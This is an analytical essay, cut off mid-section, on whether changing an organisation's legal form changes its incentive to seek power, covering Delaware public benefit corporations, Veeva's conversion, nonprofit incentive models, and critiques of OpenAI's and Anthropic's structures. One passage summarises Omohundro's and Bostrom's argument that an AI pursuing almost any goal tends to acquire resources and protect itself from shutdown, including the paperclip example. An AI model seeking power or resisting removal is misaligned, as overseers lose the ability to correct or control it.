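# Whether changing an organisation's legal form changes its incentive to seek control

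## What legal form settles and how to tell whether incentives changed

An organisation's legal form is the type of body it is in law, together with the charter terms that fix its purpose, its owners and who appoints its directors. Founders, legislators and regulators sometimes change that form, for instance by turning a company into a nonprofit or writing a public purpose into its charter, hoping the organisation will pursue power less. Power here means the ability to get outcomes over the objection of others, whether through capital, computing capacity, market share, political influence or security from removal. The question of whether a new form changes an organisation's incentives is old, but people now ask it about artificial intelligence (AI) companies because two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, deliberately chose unusual forms. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate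 AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) traces that choice to a fear that focusing only on profit would lead developers into unsafe decisions. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $2.01 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), legal experts warned that the demands of a public listing may impair judgement about safety decisions that would hurt the share price, such as delaying a risky model.

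### Claims, votes and lawsuits

A company's income goes first to those with fixed claims, namely staff, suppliers, lenders and the tax office. Whoever has the right to what is left holds the residual claim and has the most to gain from growth. If a firm takes in $100 million and owes $90 million in fixed claims, $10 million remains. If income then rises 10% to $110 million and fixed claims rise to $95 million, the residual grows 50% to $15 million, while the lender collects the same interest as before.

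Legal form also settles who holds the control rights, which are the rights to appoint and remove directors and to decide matters that no contract covers. These rights usually go with the residual claim, though a charter can separate the two. Legal form also settles who can go to court when directors neglect the organisation's purpose. If nobody can, the directors decide how far to follow it.

In an ordinary company the shareholders have all of this. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) quotes court decisions on the law in Delaware, where about two-thirds of the Fortune 500 incorporate. Directors there must maximise long-term value for stockholders "as residual claimants", and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. The rule is looser in practice. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that the business judgment rule,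 under which courts decline to second-guess honest and informed decisions, gives safety-minded managers significant leeway even in a conventional company. Any claim about what another legal form adds has to take this existing leeway into account.

A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to those who control it, a rule called the nondistribution constraint. The surplus stays in the organisation and serves its stated purpose. The board typically chooses its own successors. A nonprofit has no shareholders who could sue, and the state attorney general oversees its purpose instead, according to a guide to the governance of OpenAI and Anthropic by the blogger jeanne-s (2026).

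The capped-profit company is a custom design rather than a standard type. The one OpenAI created in 2019 could take investors' money while a nonprofit's board controlled it, and it capped the first investors' earnings at 100 times their investment. An investor who put in *I*, and whose share of the profits came to *R*, would receive the smaller of *R* and 100 × *I*, and the nonprofit would take the rest. A stake of $10 million could return up to $1 billion. Below the cap, an extra dollar of profit goes to the investor as it would in an ordinary company, so the cap changes the investor's incentive only for outcomes above it. Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, told Engadget that a hundredfold return is exceptional in any case (*Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*).

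A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of those the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. It can distribute profits to shareholders, with no cap on their returns.

| Form | Residual claim | Control rights | Who can sue over the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Shareholders, without limit | Shareholders elect the board | Shareholders, in defence of their own returns |
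| Nonprofit | Nobody; the surplus stays inside | Usually the board itself | The state attorney general |
| Capped-profit company (OpenAI's design of 2019) | Investors up to the cap, the nonprofit above it | The nonprofit's board | The attorney general, through oversight of the nonprofit |
| PBC (Delaware) | Shareholders, without limit | Shareholders elect the board | Shareholders above a minimum holding |

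The PBC row differs from the ordinary company's only in its last column. McDonnell and Rozenshtein's main complaint about the form is that it relies on statements of purpose, directors' duties and disclosure without changing who chooses the people who decide. A company can go further by adding its own terms to the statute's, as Anthropic did when it gave a trust with no profit stake the right to elect directors.

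### The Delaware statute, step by step

The legal form grew out of a private certificate. B Lab, a nonprofit, lets companies that complete a self-assessment and pay an annual fee call themselves B Corps, a label with no legal force. B Lab wanted something more permanent, so it lobbied state legislatures for a statute. Maryland passed the first in 2010, according to Engadget, and Delaware passed its own version in 2013.

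The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's charter to name one or more specific public benefits, which the company chooses itself. It defines a public benefit broadly, as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on some category of persons, entities, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders.

Directors then have a duty to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. The statute does not weight or rank the three. A board may not ignore the public benefit altogether, but it does not have to put that benefit above profit.

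The next provisions protect the directors. A balancing decision satisfies their duties to the company and its stockholders if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The public benefit provisions create no duty to the people who are meant to benefit. Owning the company's stock does not give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would do so in an ordinary company. This last provision matters for incentives because a director whose wealth is mostly in the company's shares may weigh profit against public benefit, and the law will generally still treat the decision as disinterested.

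At least once every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit. The statement must include the objectives the board set, the standards it adopted to measure progress, the facts on how the company did by those standards, and the board's own assessment of the company's success. A charter or bylaws may require the company to publish the statement or obtain an outside certificate, but the statute requires neither.

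Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, a holding worth $2 million is enough if that is less than 2%. Plaintiffs would need a $2 billion stake in an unlisted company worth $100 billion, but only $2 million of stock, or one millionth of the shares, in a listed company worth $2 trillion. Listing therefore makes suits against large companies much easier to bring. jeanne-s concludes that those who may sue over the mission have strong financial reasons not to. An advocacy group might buy enough stock to sue, subject to the usual rules on shareholder suits, but it would then have to overcome the protection directors have.

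For thirteen years no Delaware court ruled on what these duties mean. The first decision came on 29 July 2026 and concerned MPower Financing, a student-loan company and PBC that had run short of cash. An independent committee of its board accepted a financing deal that raised two existing lenders' share of the stock from about 25% to nearly 85%. Morris Nichols' *Chancery Dismisses Stockholder Challenge to PBC Change-of-Control Financing* (2026), a notice from the lender's law firm, describes the deal as a $20 million rescue. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee had not properly checked the market for a better offer.

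Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders, under a doctrine named *Revlon* after a 1986 case. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have no such duty, because seeking price alone contradicts their duty to balance competing interests. It then dismissed the claims under the statute's protection for informed and disinterested decisions. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, read the outcome as giving boards significant flexibility. The court left open whether it might review such a sale more strictly in future by asking whether the directors' balancing was reasonable.

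The plaintiffs in the MPower case argued about money and did not claim that the committee had neglected the public benefit, so the decision gives little indication of how a court would treat a board that had. It does establish that shareholders in a PBC have a weaker claim on their directors than shareholders elsewhere, and that no other group acquired a claim in exchange, so the board gained the discretion.

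Supporters of the public benefit corporation (PBC) value the discretion it gives a board to refuse a high bid. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said in an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News in November 2026 that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. A PBC's board could have refused. But a board that can turn away a generous buyer is also harder to remove, which gives it a kind of power. Engadget quotes a person at OpenAI who liked the PBC form because it would let the company tell an unwelcome bidder "thanks for calling and have a nice day". Shareholders who dislike the refusal can still vote the directors out if they have enough votes.

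### How Veeva changed form

In 2021 Veeva Systems, which sells cloud software to life-sciences companies, became the first listed company to convert to a public benefit corporation (PBC). By then, Delaware had lowered the vote required for conversion from 90% of outstanding shares in 2013 to two-thirds in 2015 and a simple majority in 2020, according to Cooley PubCo's *Corporation converts to PBC* (2021). The 2020 change also lets a company give up PBC status by a simple majority vote.

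Veeva formed a board committee to study the idea in September 2020 and sent shareholders its final proposal in December, according to Wilson Sonsini (2020), the law firm that advised it. Shareholders voted on 13 January 2021, and the new charter took effect on 1 February. Veeva (2021) announced that 99% of voting shareholders had approved. However, the Class B shareholders, who included the founder, could have passed the proposal alone. Veeva had about 136 million Class A shares with one vote each and 15 million Class B shares with ten votes each, so the Class B holders had about 52% of the votes. Most of the largest shareholders also supported the proposal.

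Veeva's charter now commits it to products that help make the industries it serves more productive, and to creating high-quality jobs. A growing software firm would normally do both. In the *Proxy Statement* (2020) that put the change of purpose to shareholders, Veeva's board assured them that they would keep the right to elect directors and that it expected no effect on existing financial targets. Shareholders were also asked to vote on having every director stand for election each year. That change needed two-thirds of the votes under Veeva's charter, while the change of purpose needed only a majority.

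Shareholders therefore kept the residual claim and the votes. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Veeva Systems converts to a public benefit corporation* (2021) reported that day-to-day functions would change little, and the chief executive, Peter Gassner, said that the company had always operated in the interests of customers, employees and communities as well as shareholders. Veeva's *2025 Public Benefit Corporation Report* (2025) still presented the company's public purpose as good for shareholders too.

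Veeva's conversion may still have real effects. Its board argued that customers who commit to its systems for decades would trust it more, and that the purpose would help it recruit. If so, the legal form affects the company indirectly, by changing who deals with it and who joins it. But these are commercial reasons, and when a company expects to lose nothing by a change, we cannot tell from the change whether its incentives moved.

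### Incentive, power and control

An incentive is what decision-makers stand to gain or lose from a choice, while a constraint blocks the choice whatever they would gain. A courier firm that wants its drivers to slow down can fit speed limiters to the vans, or it can pay by the hour instead of by the parcel. With limiters, the drivers still want to go fast, and one of them will eventually learn how to disconnect the device. With hourly pay, they have much less reason to speed. Legal forms contain both constraints and incentives. A power to veto a product launch is a constraint, while a cap on returns changes an incentive. Constraints can work well, but somebody has to maintain them against people who would gain from removing them.

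Profit and power are also separable. The chair of a residents' association draws no salary but may spend years fending off rivals and directing the budget. A worker with a pension fund shares in the profits of hundreds of companies but has no say in any of them. A rule about who may receive dividends addresses the desire for profit, but it does not restrain a director who wants influence for its own sake or sincerely believes that the mission requires more of it.

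Formal control is the legal right to decide, and real control is the ability to make a decision hold. A restaurant's owners have the right to dismiss the chef, but if the cooks and regular customers would follow the chef elsewhere, the owners will hesitate to do so and may later ask the chef to come back. OpenAI's nonprofit board had formal control when it dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, but it took him back within about a week under pressure from investors and staff. A charter can assign formal control, but real control depends on who can leave, who supplies the money, and whom the staff would follow.

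### Four questions, and what counts as evidence

These distinctions yield four questions that one can put to any organisation, whatever its trade or century:

1. Who gains from growth? The answer includes founders, managers and staff with shares, as well as outside investors.
2. Who decides, on paper and in fact?
3. Who can enforce the purpose, and do they have a reason to try?
4. What did the organisation do when its purpose and its power pulled apart?

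For Veeva, the answers to the first two questions are the same before and after 2021. The third answer changes slightly, because shareholders with a large enough holding can now sue over the balance. The fourth question has no clear answer, since the company describes social and economic benefits as complementary.

The fourth question is the hardest to answer and the most informative. When purpose and profit favour the same action, a company committed to its purpose will act like one that pursues only profit. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the real test for Anthropic comes if and when the public benefit becomes costly. The best evidence that a legal form has changed incentives is therefore that an organisation gave up something valuable, such as revenue, market share or a position of influence, when similar organisations with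 another form faced the same choice and did not.

How a company's conduct compares with its competitors' matters as much as what it gave up. If every company in an industry withdraws a dangerous product, the law or the fear of lawsuits is a likelier explanation than anyone's charter. A company may also lose little by holding back. Anthropic decided in 2026 to hold back a powerful model. Gadinis, quoted by NPR, said the founders and the trust agreed on the delay, but at a time when they felt they were ahead of their rivals.

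Organisations also choose their own legal forms, and those with scruples may be more likely to choose a restrictive one. If Gassner was right that Veeva had always worked this way, the PBC statute did not cause its good conduct after 2021. The clearest cases are ones where an outside authority imposed the form, or where one organisation faced the same temptation before and after a change. It also helps to know who prevented an action. If a court or an oversight body stopped managers who wanted to go ahead, a constraint worked but the managers' incentive did not change. Their incentive may have changed if they held back unprompted and gave something up by doing so.

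A mission statement meets none of these tests. It is so easy to write that a company can publish one whether or not it means it. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus with no legal obligation to follow it, and critics have accused the company of abandoning it. Putting a mission statement in a charter helps less than one might expect. *The Value of a Public Benefit Corporation* examines the purpose statements of the most economically significant PBCs and finds most of them too vague and aspirational to have legal significance or even to reliably constrain conduct. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) reports that critics call the form unworkable, and at best a means of greenwashing or a thin disguise for ordinary profit-seeking.

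A company accepts limits on its directors' freedom when it adopts a charter clause that gives more people the right to sue or requires an outside body to certify progress. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024) looks for such terms in 359 charters. It matches each of the nineteen PBCs that had ever been listed, excluding those that went public by merging with a shell company, with twenty ordinary companies of similar size. The study's premise is that the statute's default rules are too weak to commit a company to its stated benefit, so any firm commitment has to come from terms the company adds.

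## The arguments that form changes what an organisation seeks, and the arguments that it does not

The best-known argument that legal form changes incentives starts with customers who cannot check what they have paid for. Someone who pays for a parent's care in a distant nursing home seldom sees what the staff do there. The owner of a for-profit home can take the fee, spend less on care and keep the difference. Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar, called this contract failure in *The Role of the Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), because no contract the customer could enforce would prevent it. Managers of a nonprofit can neglect the residents too, but the nondistribution constraint bars them from paying themselves what they save. They gain less by cheating, so customers and donors have more reason to trust them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) describes this as the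 standard explanation, for decades, of why some businesses organise as nonprofits.

Hansmann claims that the nonprofit form changes a manager's incentives. The manager can still run a shabby home, but most of the reward for doing so is gone.

### Glaeser and Shleifer's model

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, model the idea mathematically and ask why a completely selfish founder would give up the right to profits. In their model, the founder chooses a legal form, sells one unit of a product at a price *P*, and only then decides on its quality, *q*. Quality costs *c(q)*, and each extra unit of it costs more than the last. Courts cannot verify quality. Shoddy work hurts the founder a little, through a worse reputation or a bad conscience, and he loses *b* for every unit by which quality falls short of the best possible level, *q\**.

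In a for-profit firm the founder keeps all the profit, so he chooses *q* to maximise

*P* − *c(q)* − *b*(*q\** − *q*).

He already has the customer's money, so raising quality by one unit costs him *c′(q)* and spares him a loss of *b*. He raises quality until *c′(q)* = *b*.

In a nonprofit he can enjoy the surplus only as perquisites, such as a better office, longer holidays or a shorter working day. A dollar spent this way is worth only a fraction *d* of a dollar to him, since with cash he could have bought the same things or something he liked better. He now maximises

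*d*[*P* − *c(q)*] − *b*(*q\** − *q*)

and stops where *c′(q)* = *b*/*d*.

Suppose *c(q)* = *q*²/2, so *c′(q)* = *q*, and let *b* = 1 and *d* = 0.5. The for-profit founder chooses a quality of 1 and the nonprofit founder a quality of 2. They have the same conscience and the same costs, but a dollar saved on quality is worth only 50 cents to the nonprofit founder, so he spends more on it.

Customers foresee this and will pay a nonprofit more. Say they pay $5 if they expect a quality of 2, the best possible, and $2 if they expect a quality of 1. The for-profit founder receives $2, spends $0.50 and loses the equivalent of $1 in reputation or conscience, which leaves him with $0.50. The nonprofit founder receives $5, spends $2 and gets only half the value of the remaining $3, or $1.50. A founder would therefore choose the nonprofit out of greed alone. If customers cared less about quality and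 paid $4 for a quality of 1, the for-profit founder would end up with $2.50, so he would choose the for-profit instead.

The choice also reverses when the business becomes lucrative. If customers will pay $10 for the best quality and $7 for the lower one, the for-profit founder ends up with $5.50 and the nonprofit founder with $4. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. They add that the commitment is worth something only if the founder cannot later convert the firm and pocket the profits, though they considered American law a fairly credible barrier. Together, these results suggest that a nonprofit's leaders will be most tempted to convert it when its expected profits have grown large.

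Some evidence fits the model. Warren, in *Nonprofits and The Power of Weak Incentives*, cites a comparison of credit-card contracts in which credit unions, which have no outside owners, charged lower penalty fees than banks and higher introductory interest rates. They made less money from customers' mistakes and more from the advertised price. Warren also reports that nonprofits come to resemble for-profit firms as their finances worsen. He suggests that the first few dollars, which an organisation needs to stay open, are worth nearly as much to a nonprofit as to a for-profit firm. If so, *d* is close to 1 for an organisation struggling to survive and falls only once its finances are secure. A laboratory that must raise billions for its next data centre may never reach that security.

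Others doubt that the legal form is needed, or that it works. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Relational Sanctions against Non-Profit Organizations* (2014) raises the objection that strong enough market sanctions should produce good quality whatever the form. Glaeser and Shleifer largely accept this for ordinary goods. They point out that patients can get a second opinion from another doctor, which may be why nonprofit hospitals exist and nonprofit doctors do not. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, challenges the form more directly, finding that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It argues that comparing what a nonprofit manager and a for-profit manager would each gain by cheating is a methodological mistake.

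Such a comparison could mislead if *b* also differs between the two forms. Quality depends on *b*/*d*, and the model assumes that the founder's *b* is the same under both. But a nonprofit manager with no shareholders to face may also suffer less when quality is poor. If *b* falls to 0.5 along with *d*, the nonprofit's quality drops back to 1 and its advantage disappears.

### When the prize is control

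Under the nondistribution constraint, those in charge still decide how the organisation spends its surplus. That surplus is of little use to a founder who wants personal luxuries, but it may serve him almost as well as cash if he wants to lead his field, hire its best people and have access to ministers. In the model, such a founder has a *d* close to 1.

Glaeser and Shleifer wrote about quality, but *q* can stand for any restraint that costs money, such as another month of safety tests. With the same costs as before and *b* = 1, the founder's choice changes with *d* as follows:

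| Value to the founder of a dollar kept inside (*d*) | Restraint in a nonprofit | Restraint in a for-profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the founder values a dollar inside the organisation more than a dollar paid to him. He would leave the money in the organisation under either legal form, so the rule against paying it out makes no difference to him.

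In the model, a selfish founder also has reason to choose the nonprofit form only because customers pay more for quality they can trust. But the people who would benefit if an organisation held back from seeking power are often not its customers and pay it nothing. A founder needs some other motive to adopt a restrictive form for their sake, such as conscience, a wish to attract donors or staff, or a regulator's demand.

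Glaeser and Shleifer mention devices that lower *d* further. Nonprofits often fill their boards with donors or with people who have no interest in perquisites, and many schools and hospitals are run by religious bodies that limit their members' consumption. Equivalent devices for control would make it less enjoyable or less secure, such as term limits or a ceiling on the organisation's size. Nonprofit law does not impose these by default, and a board that chooses its own successors is hard to remove.

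### Power as a means to almost any large aim

The first argument that form is nominal comes from writing about machines. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI system pursuing almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and protect itself unless its designers prevented it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, developed the point in *Superintelligence* (2014). Applied to organisations, the argument has three premises:

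1. The organisation has an aim so large that it could always do more towards it.
2. Money, skilled staff, computing capacity and security from removal help with nearly any such aim.
3. The people in charge choose whatever means serve the aim best.

Organisations will seek power whatever their aim. A company that wants to sell the most cancer drugs and a charity that wants to cure the most patients will both want more laboratories, and neither will want to be shut down. Converting the company into a charity would only give it a different reason to expand.

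The first premise fails for a limited purpose. A trust that exists to keep a village bridge in repair has no use for a second bridge. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of aim, which they call satisficing, for AI systems and the economy around them. Satisficing means reaching several separate thresholds at once without pushing any single objective to the extreme. They contrast it with Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips.

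But a limited aim removes only part of the motive. Bostrom pointed out that a machine with the goal of making exactly a million paperclips might go on building equipment to check its count. Organisations do something similar when they save against every conceivable misfortune. The bridge's trustees, for example, could spend a century building up a reserve against floods. Glaeser and Shleifer note that nonprofits may retain profits for long periods and that universities have done so for centuries.

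Restraint can also be part of a company's stated purpose, for instance if its charter forbids it to acquire territory or to grow past a certain size. Expansion then counts as a failure to achieve that purpose. But a charter cannot make directors want the purpose written in it. If they privately hold a larger aim, the clause is only a constraint on them, and somebody has to enforce it.

The argument is therefore strongest against the broad purposes that AI developers have adopted. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. No amount of growth would complete that task, and a director could sincerely defend almost any expansion as a step towards it.

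The third premise is weaker for organisations than for machines. The machine in the argument has one goal, while an organisation's conduct results from the interests of many people, most of whom gain little when it wins more influence. A laboratory technician may prefer a quiet year to a larger market share. How much this slows an organisation's pursuit of influence depends on how it pays its staff.

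### Losing capital and staff by holding back

A second argument is that the market will force a restrained organisation to change course or shrink, even if its leaders sincerely want restraint. Restraint costs money, and investors and skilled staff leave for organisations where they earn more. Over time, most of the large organisations left will be the ones that pursued growth.

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, describe one version of this process, which they call amoral drift. They assume that shareholders care about doing right, but only as far as they feel responsible for the outcome. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a clean company and run it in a dirtier, more profitable way. One shareholder would give up $5,000 to keep the company clean if the decision were his alone, so he would refuse the bidder's $1,000 premium on his shares.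 But he owns so little of the stock that his shares have perhaps a one in a thousand chance of deciding the outcome. He therefore weighs the harm at only $5 against the $1,000 premium, and sells. If the other shareholders reason the same way, the bid succeeds even though each of them would have refused it alone.

Directors who want to keep their posts anticipate a takeover and adopt the dirty strategy first. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adds that boards tend to believe the law requires them to maximise shareholder value, so the drift can occur even without a credible bidder.

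The shareholder would behave differently in a vote on company policy. He gets the $1,000 only if the dirty policy wins, so his ballot has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding both the money and the harm. The harm still outweighs the money five to one, so he votes to stay clean. This is why Hart and Zingales want shareholders to vote on policy. According to ProMarket, the drift follows if shareholders judge an action only by its consequences, but not if they follow Kant's rule of acting only as they could want everyone to act.

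A founder can protect the company by writing its purpose into the charter, issuing shares with unequal votes, or giving control to a board that shareholders cannot remove, as in a charitable foundation. The Harvard chapter observes that all of these shift power from shareholders to the board or a controlling shareholder. So a founder who wants the company to seek less power has to make someone inside it harder to remove.

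The chapter itself argues that AI companies have guarded against the wrong people. Before they list on an exchange, they have few dispersed shareholders to fear. But they give shares to scarce researchers as pay, and to the technology companies that supply their computing capacity. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders". Like ordinary shareholders, they stand to gain from growth, but they can also cripple the company by leaving. A salaried employee has some reason to prefer a stable employer to a bold one, because he would lose his job if a gamble failed and earn nothing extra if it succeeded. An employee with shares worth millions has much less reason to be cautious, particularly if rivals would hire him the next day.

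Legal form can change what an organisation seeks by influencing who joins it. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, founders who care more about quality (those with a higher *b*) gain most from nonprofit status under fairly general conditions. The form can also signal to outsiders that the founder cares. Similarly, people who want to become rich may choose to work elsewhere. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, point out that nonprofit businesses have thrived in some industries, and suggest that this may be partly because they are more stable. The CLS Blue Sky summary of the theory lists IKEA, Carlsberg and most hospitals and universities as examples, so the market does not always eliminate such enterprises.

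This kind of selection is weakest where an organisation needs rare skills and a lot of capital, and its effect fades if the organisation later pays its idealists in shares. The Harvard chapter therefore discusses ways to change what people gain, such as awarding employees more shares if the company meets its safety goals and fewer if accidents occur. This would require measuring safety, however, and such awards typically pay out after three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear.

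Another proposal is a bond that the company need not repay if it keeps to its social goals. A company that had borrowed $1 billion this way would lose $1 billion by abandoning those goals, which might deter it if it stood to gain $500 million but not if it stood to gain $10 billion. A related kind of low-interest debt turns into shares if the founders drop the mission, which dilutes everyone else's holding. Both need lenders willing to give up returns for the mission, and according to the chapter, AI companies probably could not find enough of them.

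### Rights without motives, and motives without rights

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, of Harvard Law School, made the third argument in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). They argued that company leaders who promise to serve staff, customers and communities as well as shareholders still respond to the people who can reward, replace or sue them. In an ordinary company those people are the shareholders, and executives' pay and careers also depend largely on how the shares perform. Leaders will therefore treat other groups well when it benefits shareholders, and seldom go further. Bebchuk and Tallarita warned that a duty to everybody could also give directors more discretion, making them less answerable to shareholders without making them answerable to anyone else. The MPower ruling gave PBC boards more discretion of this kind.

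The same problem appears in other legal forms. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the attorney general can sue when a nonprofit neglects its purpose, and the nonprofit's directors usually can too, but the directors would have to sue their own colleagues, and the attorney general has many other organisations to watch. A purpose trust, which holds property for a declared aim instead of for named people, has no beneficiaries who could complain, so its creator has to appoint an enforcer. Anthropic's lawyers say that the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of its stockholders can enforce the terms of its trust. *Amoral Drift* doubts that stockholders would ever sue trustees for permitting something unsafe but profitable.

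A purpose can, however, shape conduct without a lawsuit if it affects who decides. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) that contracts cannot foresee every situation, so it matters who has the right to decide in the situations they omit. Suppose engineers discover, a week before launch, that a model has a dangerous ability nobody had anticipated. No charter will have a rule for that ability. Directors chosen by shareholders have a reason to launch, while directors chosen by a body that holds no shares can delay.

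Bebchuk and Tallarita's argument therefore counts heavily against a legal form that adds duties without changing who holds the votes, as the PBC statute does, but less against one that transfers votes to other people. Hwang and Lund's theory supports this distinction because it treats shareholder control as only one way of keeping managers to their task.

A mission guardian still needs a motive of its own. A trustee with no stake in profit gains nothing by approving a dangerous launch, but he may also gain nothing by opposing it, and opposing it is unpleasant. The Harvard chapter cites research suggesting that foundation-owned companies flourish when the foundation's directors think of themselves as virtual owners. A charter that creates the trustee's position cannot guarantee that whoever fills it will think this way.

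### The critique of aligned structuring

Gad Weiss's 2026 article *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* is the most direct attack on the AI companies' designs. Weiss uses "aligned structuring" to mean arrangements that distribute control and profits to put the public interest first. OpenAI's and Anthropic's are the leading examples. He thinks the importance of these arrangements is largely overstated. In an earlier summary for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, he examined three parts of the design: outside guardians with control rights, caps on profits, and unusual types of company.

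He argues that outside guardians receive formal control, while investors, founders and suppliers of computing capacity keep much of the real control because the company depends on what they provide. He adds that harm can come from ignorance as well as greed. An independent trustee has less reason to hide a danger than a founder with shares, but also knows less about the product and may fail to notice the danger.

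Weiss also argues that profit caps are often ineffective or easy to get around, especially when an investor has strategic aims or can profit through another channel. For example, a cloud-computing company might invest $1 billion in an AI developer under a cap of $10 billion. If the developer then spent $20 billion on the investor's computing services, and 30% of that was profit, the investor would earn $6 billion outside the cap. It would earn more the faster the developer grew, even if the developer never made a profit. The investor may also want to use the developer's technology in its own products or keep it from a rival, and a cap on returns does not reduce either incentive.

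He also argues that an owner who cares only about money may still support safety, because an accident would reduce the company's later value. A cap reduces the owner's share in that value. If the owner expects to reach the cap anyway, a careful launch only makes him wait longer for the same amount.

But a cap also makes long-odds gambles less attractive. Suppose a cautious plan returns $80 for every dollar invested, while a reckless one has a one-in-five chance of returning $600 and otherwise returns nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan is worth $120 on average, so an investor who goes by averages prefers it. With a cap of $100, it is worth $20, and the investor prefers the cautious plan. A cap therefore encourages safety when the danger is a gamble on an enormous prize, but it can also discourage spending on precautions that pay off late. Both effects disappear if investors do not expect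 their returns to come near the cap.

Like McDonnell and Rozenshtein, Weiss thinks an ordinary company's directors already have leeway to favour safety, so unusual types of company add little. Investors can also promise in advance not to sue. He thinks these doubtful benefits come with clear drawbacks. Investors may put their money elsewhere, the best researchers may go to rivals if their pay is capped, and founders may work less hard if outsiders can dismiss them. He expects start-ups less famous than OpenAI or Anthropic to suffer most.

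These objections conflict, because a cap that investors can easily get around should not frighten them away. Weiss could answer that only some investors can get around it. A large technology company can do so by selling computing services, but a pension fund has none to sell and loses by the cap. A cap would then shift investment towards those with the strongest strategic interest in the developer's growth. This would be worse than having no effect, though Weiss's argument is theoretical and does not measure how often it happens. He also says that two companies are too small a sample for reliable conclusions.

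Weiss suggests that existing designs of this kind may work better at publicising a company's commitment to safety than at enforcing it, though he does not claim that every such design must fail. Campaigners had urged policymakers to block OpenAI's restructuring, and he advises policymakers to find out how power is actually distributed before they defend a structure.

### The proposal to convert AI laboratories

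O'Neill and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that AI companies compete for profit, data and market dominance because the economy rewards growth, and that technical safety work cannot succeed while those rewards remain. They therefore propose that the core AI laboratories could become not-for-profits with a social purpose and collective ownership. They also see a strong argument for nationalising AI development or running it through an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. They cite research suggesting that democratically owned not-for-profit companies are more likely to meet people's real needs and respond to environmental problems.

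The proposal goes further than a PBC charter because it would both remove the residual claim and move the control rights. Collective ownership is meant to stop a founder from giving up the profits but keeping control, which a plain nonprofit allows. How well it would do so depends on who would vote, how the laboratories would pay for computing capacity without shareholders, and what the present owners would receive, none of which the paper specifies. A laboratory with millions of nominal owners might in practice be controlled by its managers, since each owner would have as little influence as the small shareholder facing a takeover bid.

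The effect also depends on how many laboratories convert. If only one did, its rivals could hire away its researchers by offering them shares, and amoral drift would begin. If all of them converted at once, that pressure would ease, but governments might still push their national laboratories to stay ahead of other countries'. The instrumental argument would also still apply, because a laboratory meant to benefit all of humanity can always use more computing capacity.

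Besides changes in ownership, O'Neill and colleagues want limited aims instead of maximisation, and caps on resources, which for AI could mean limits on data centres' energy use or on computing itself. Such a cap is a constraint that would bind an ordinary company as tightly as a nonprofit. Weiss's objection to formal structures is weaker against a cap, because a regulator can meter a data centre's electricity without knowing who really controls the company.

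## The East India Company under laws against conquest and profit

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. It had private shareholders, a monopoly and, later, an army. In 1784 the British Parliament declared conquest in India to be against national policy. In 1833 it ended the Company's trade and limited the shareholders' profit to a guaranteed fixed return. The Company went on annexing territory under both laws, and by 1857 it ruled or dominated almost the whole subcontinent. The case is a useful test because Parliament imposed both changes on the Company.

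### Who owned the Company and who ran it

The Company's trading posts needed troops and forts, and Charles II had allowed it to make war on local powers. *Speeches and Documents on Indian Policy* (Keith, 1922) describes how its officials became the real rulers of Bengal. The Company defeated the province's nawab, or governor, at Plassey in 1757 and a wider alliance at Buxar in 1764. The Mughal emperor then granted it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and its neighbours. The officials had miserable salaries and made their fortunes through private trade. From 1767 Parliament required the Company to pay £400,000 a year to keep its territories, which Keith regards as tacit connivance at misgovernment. After a famine in 1770 that, by his account, cut Bengal's population by a third, the directors had to ask for relief from the payment, and Parliament began to legislate on how the Company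 governed.

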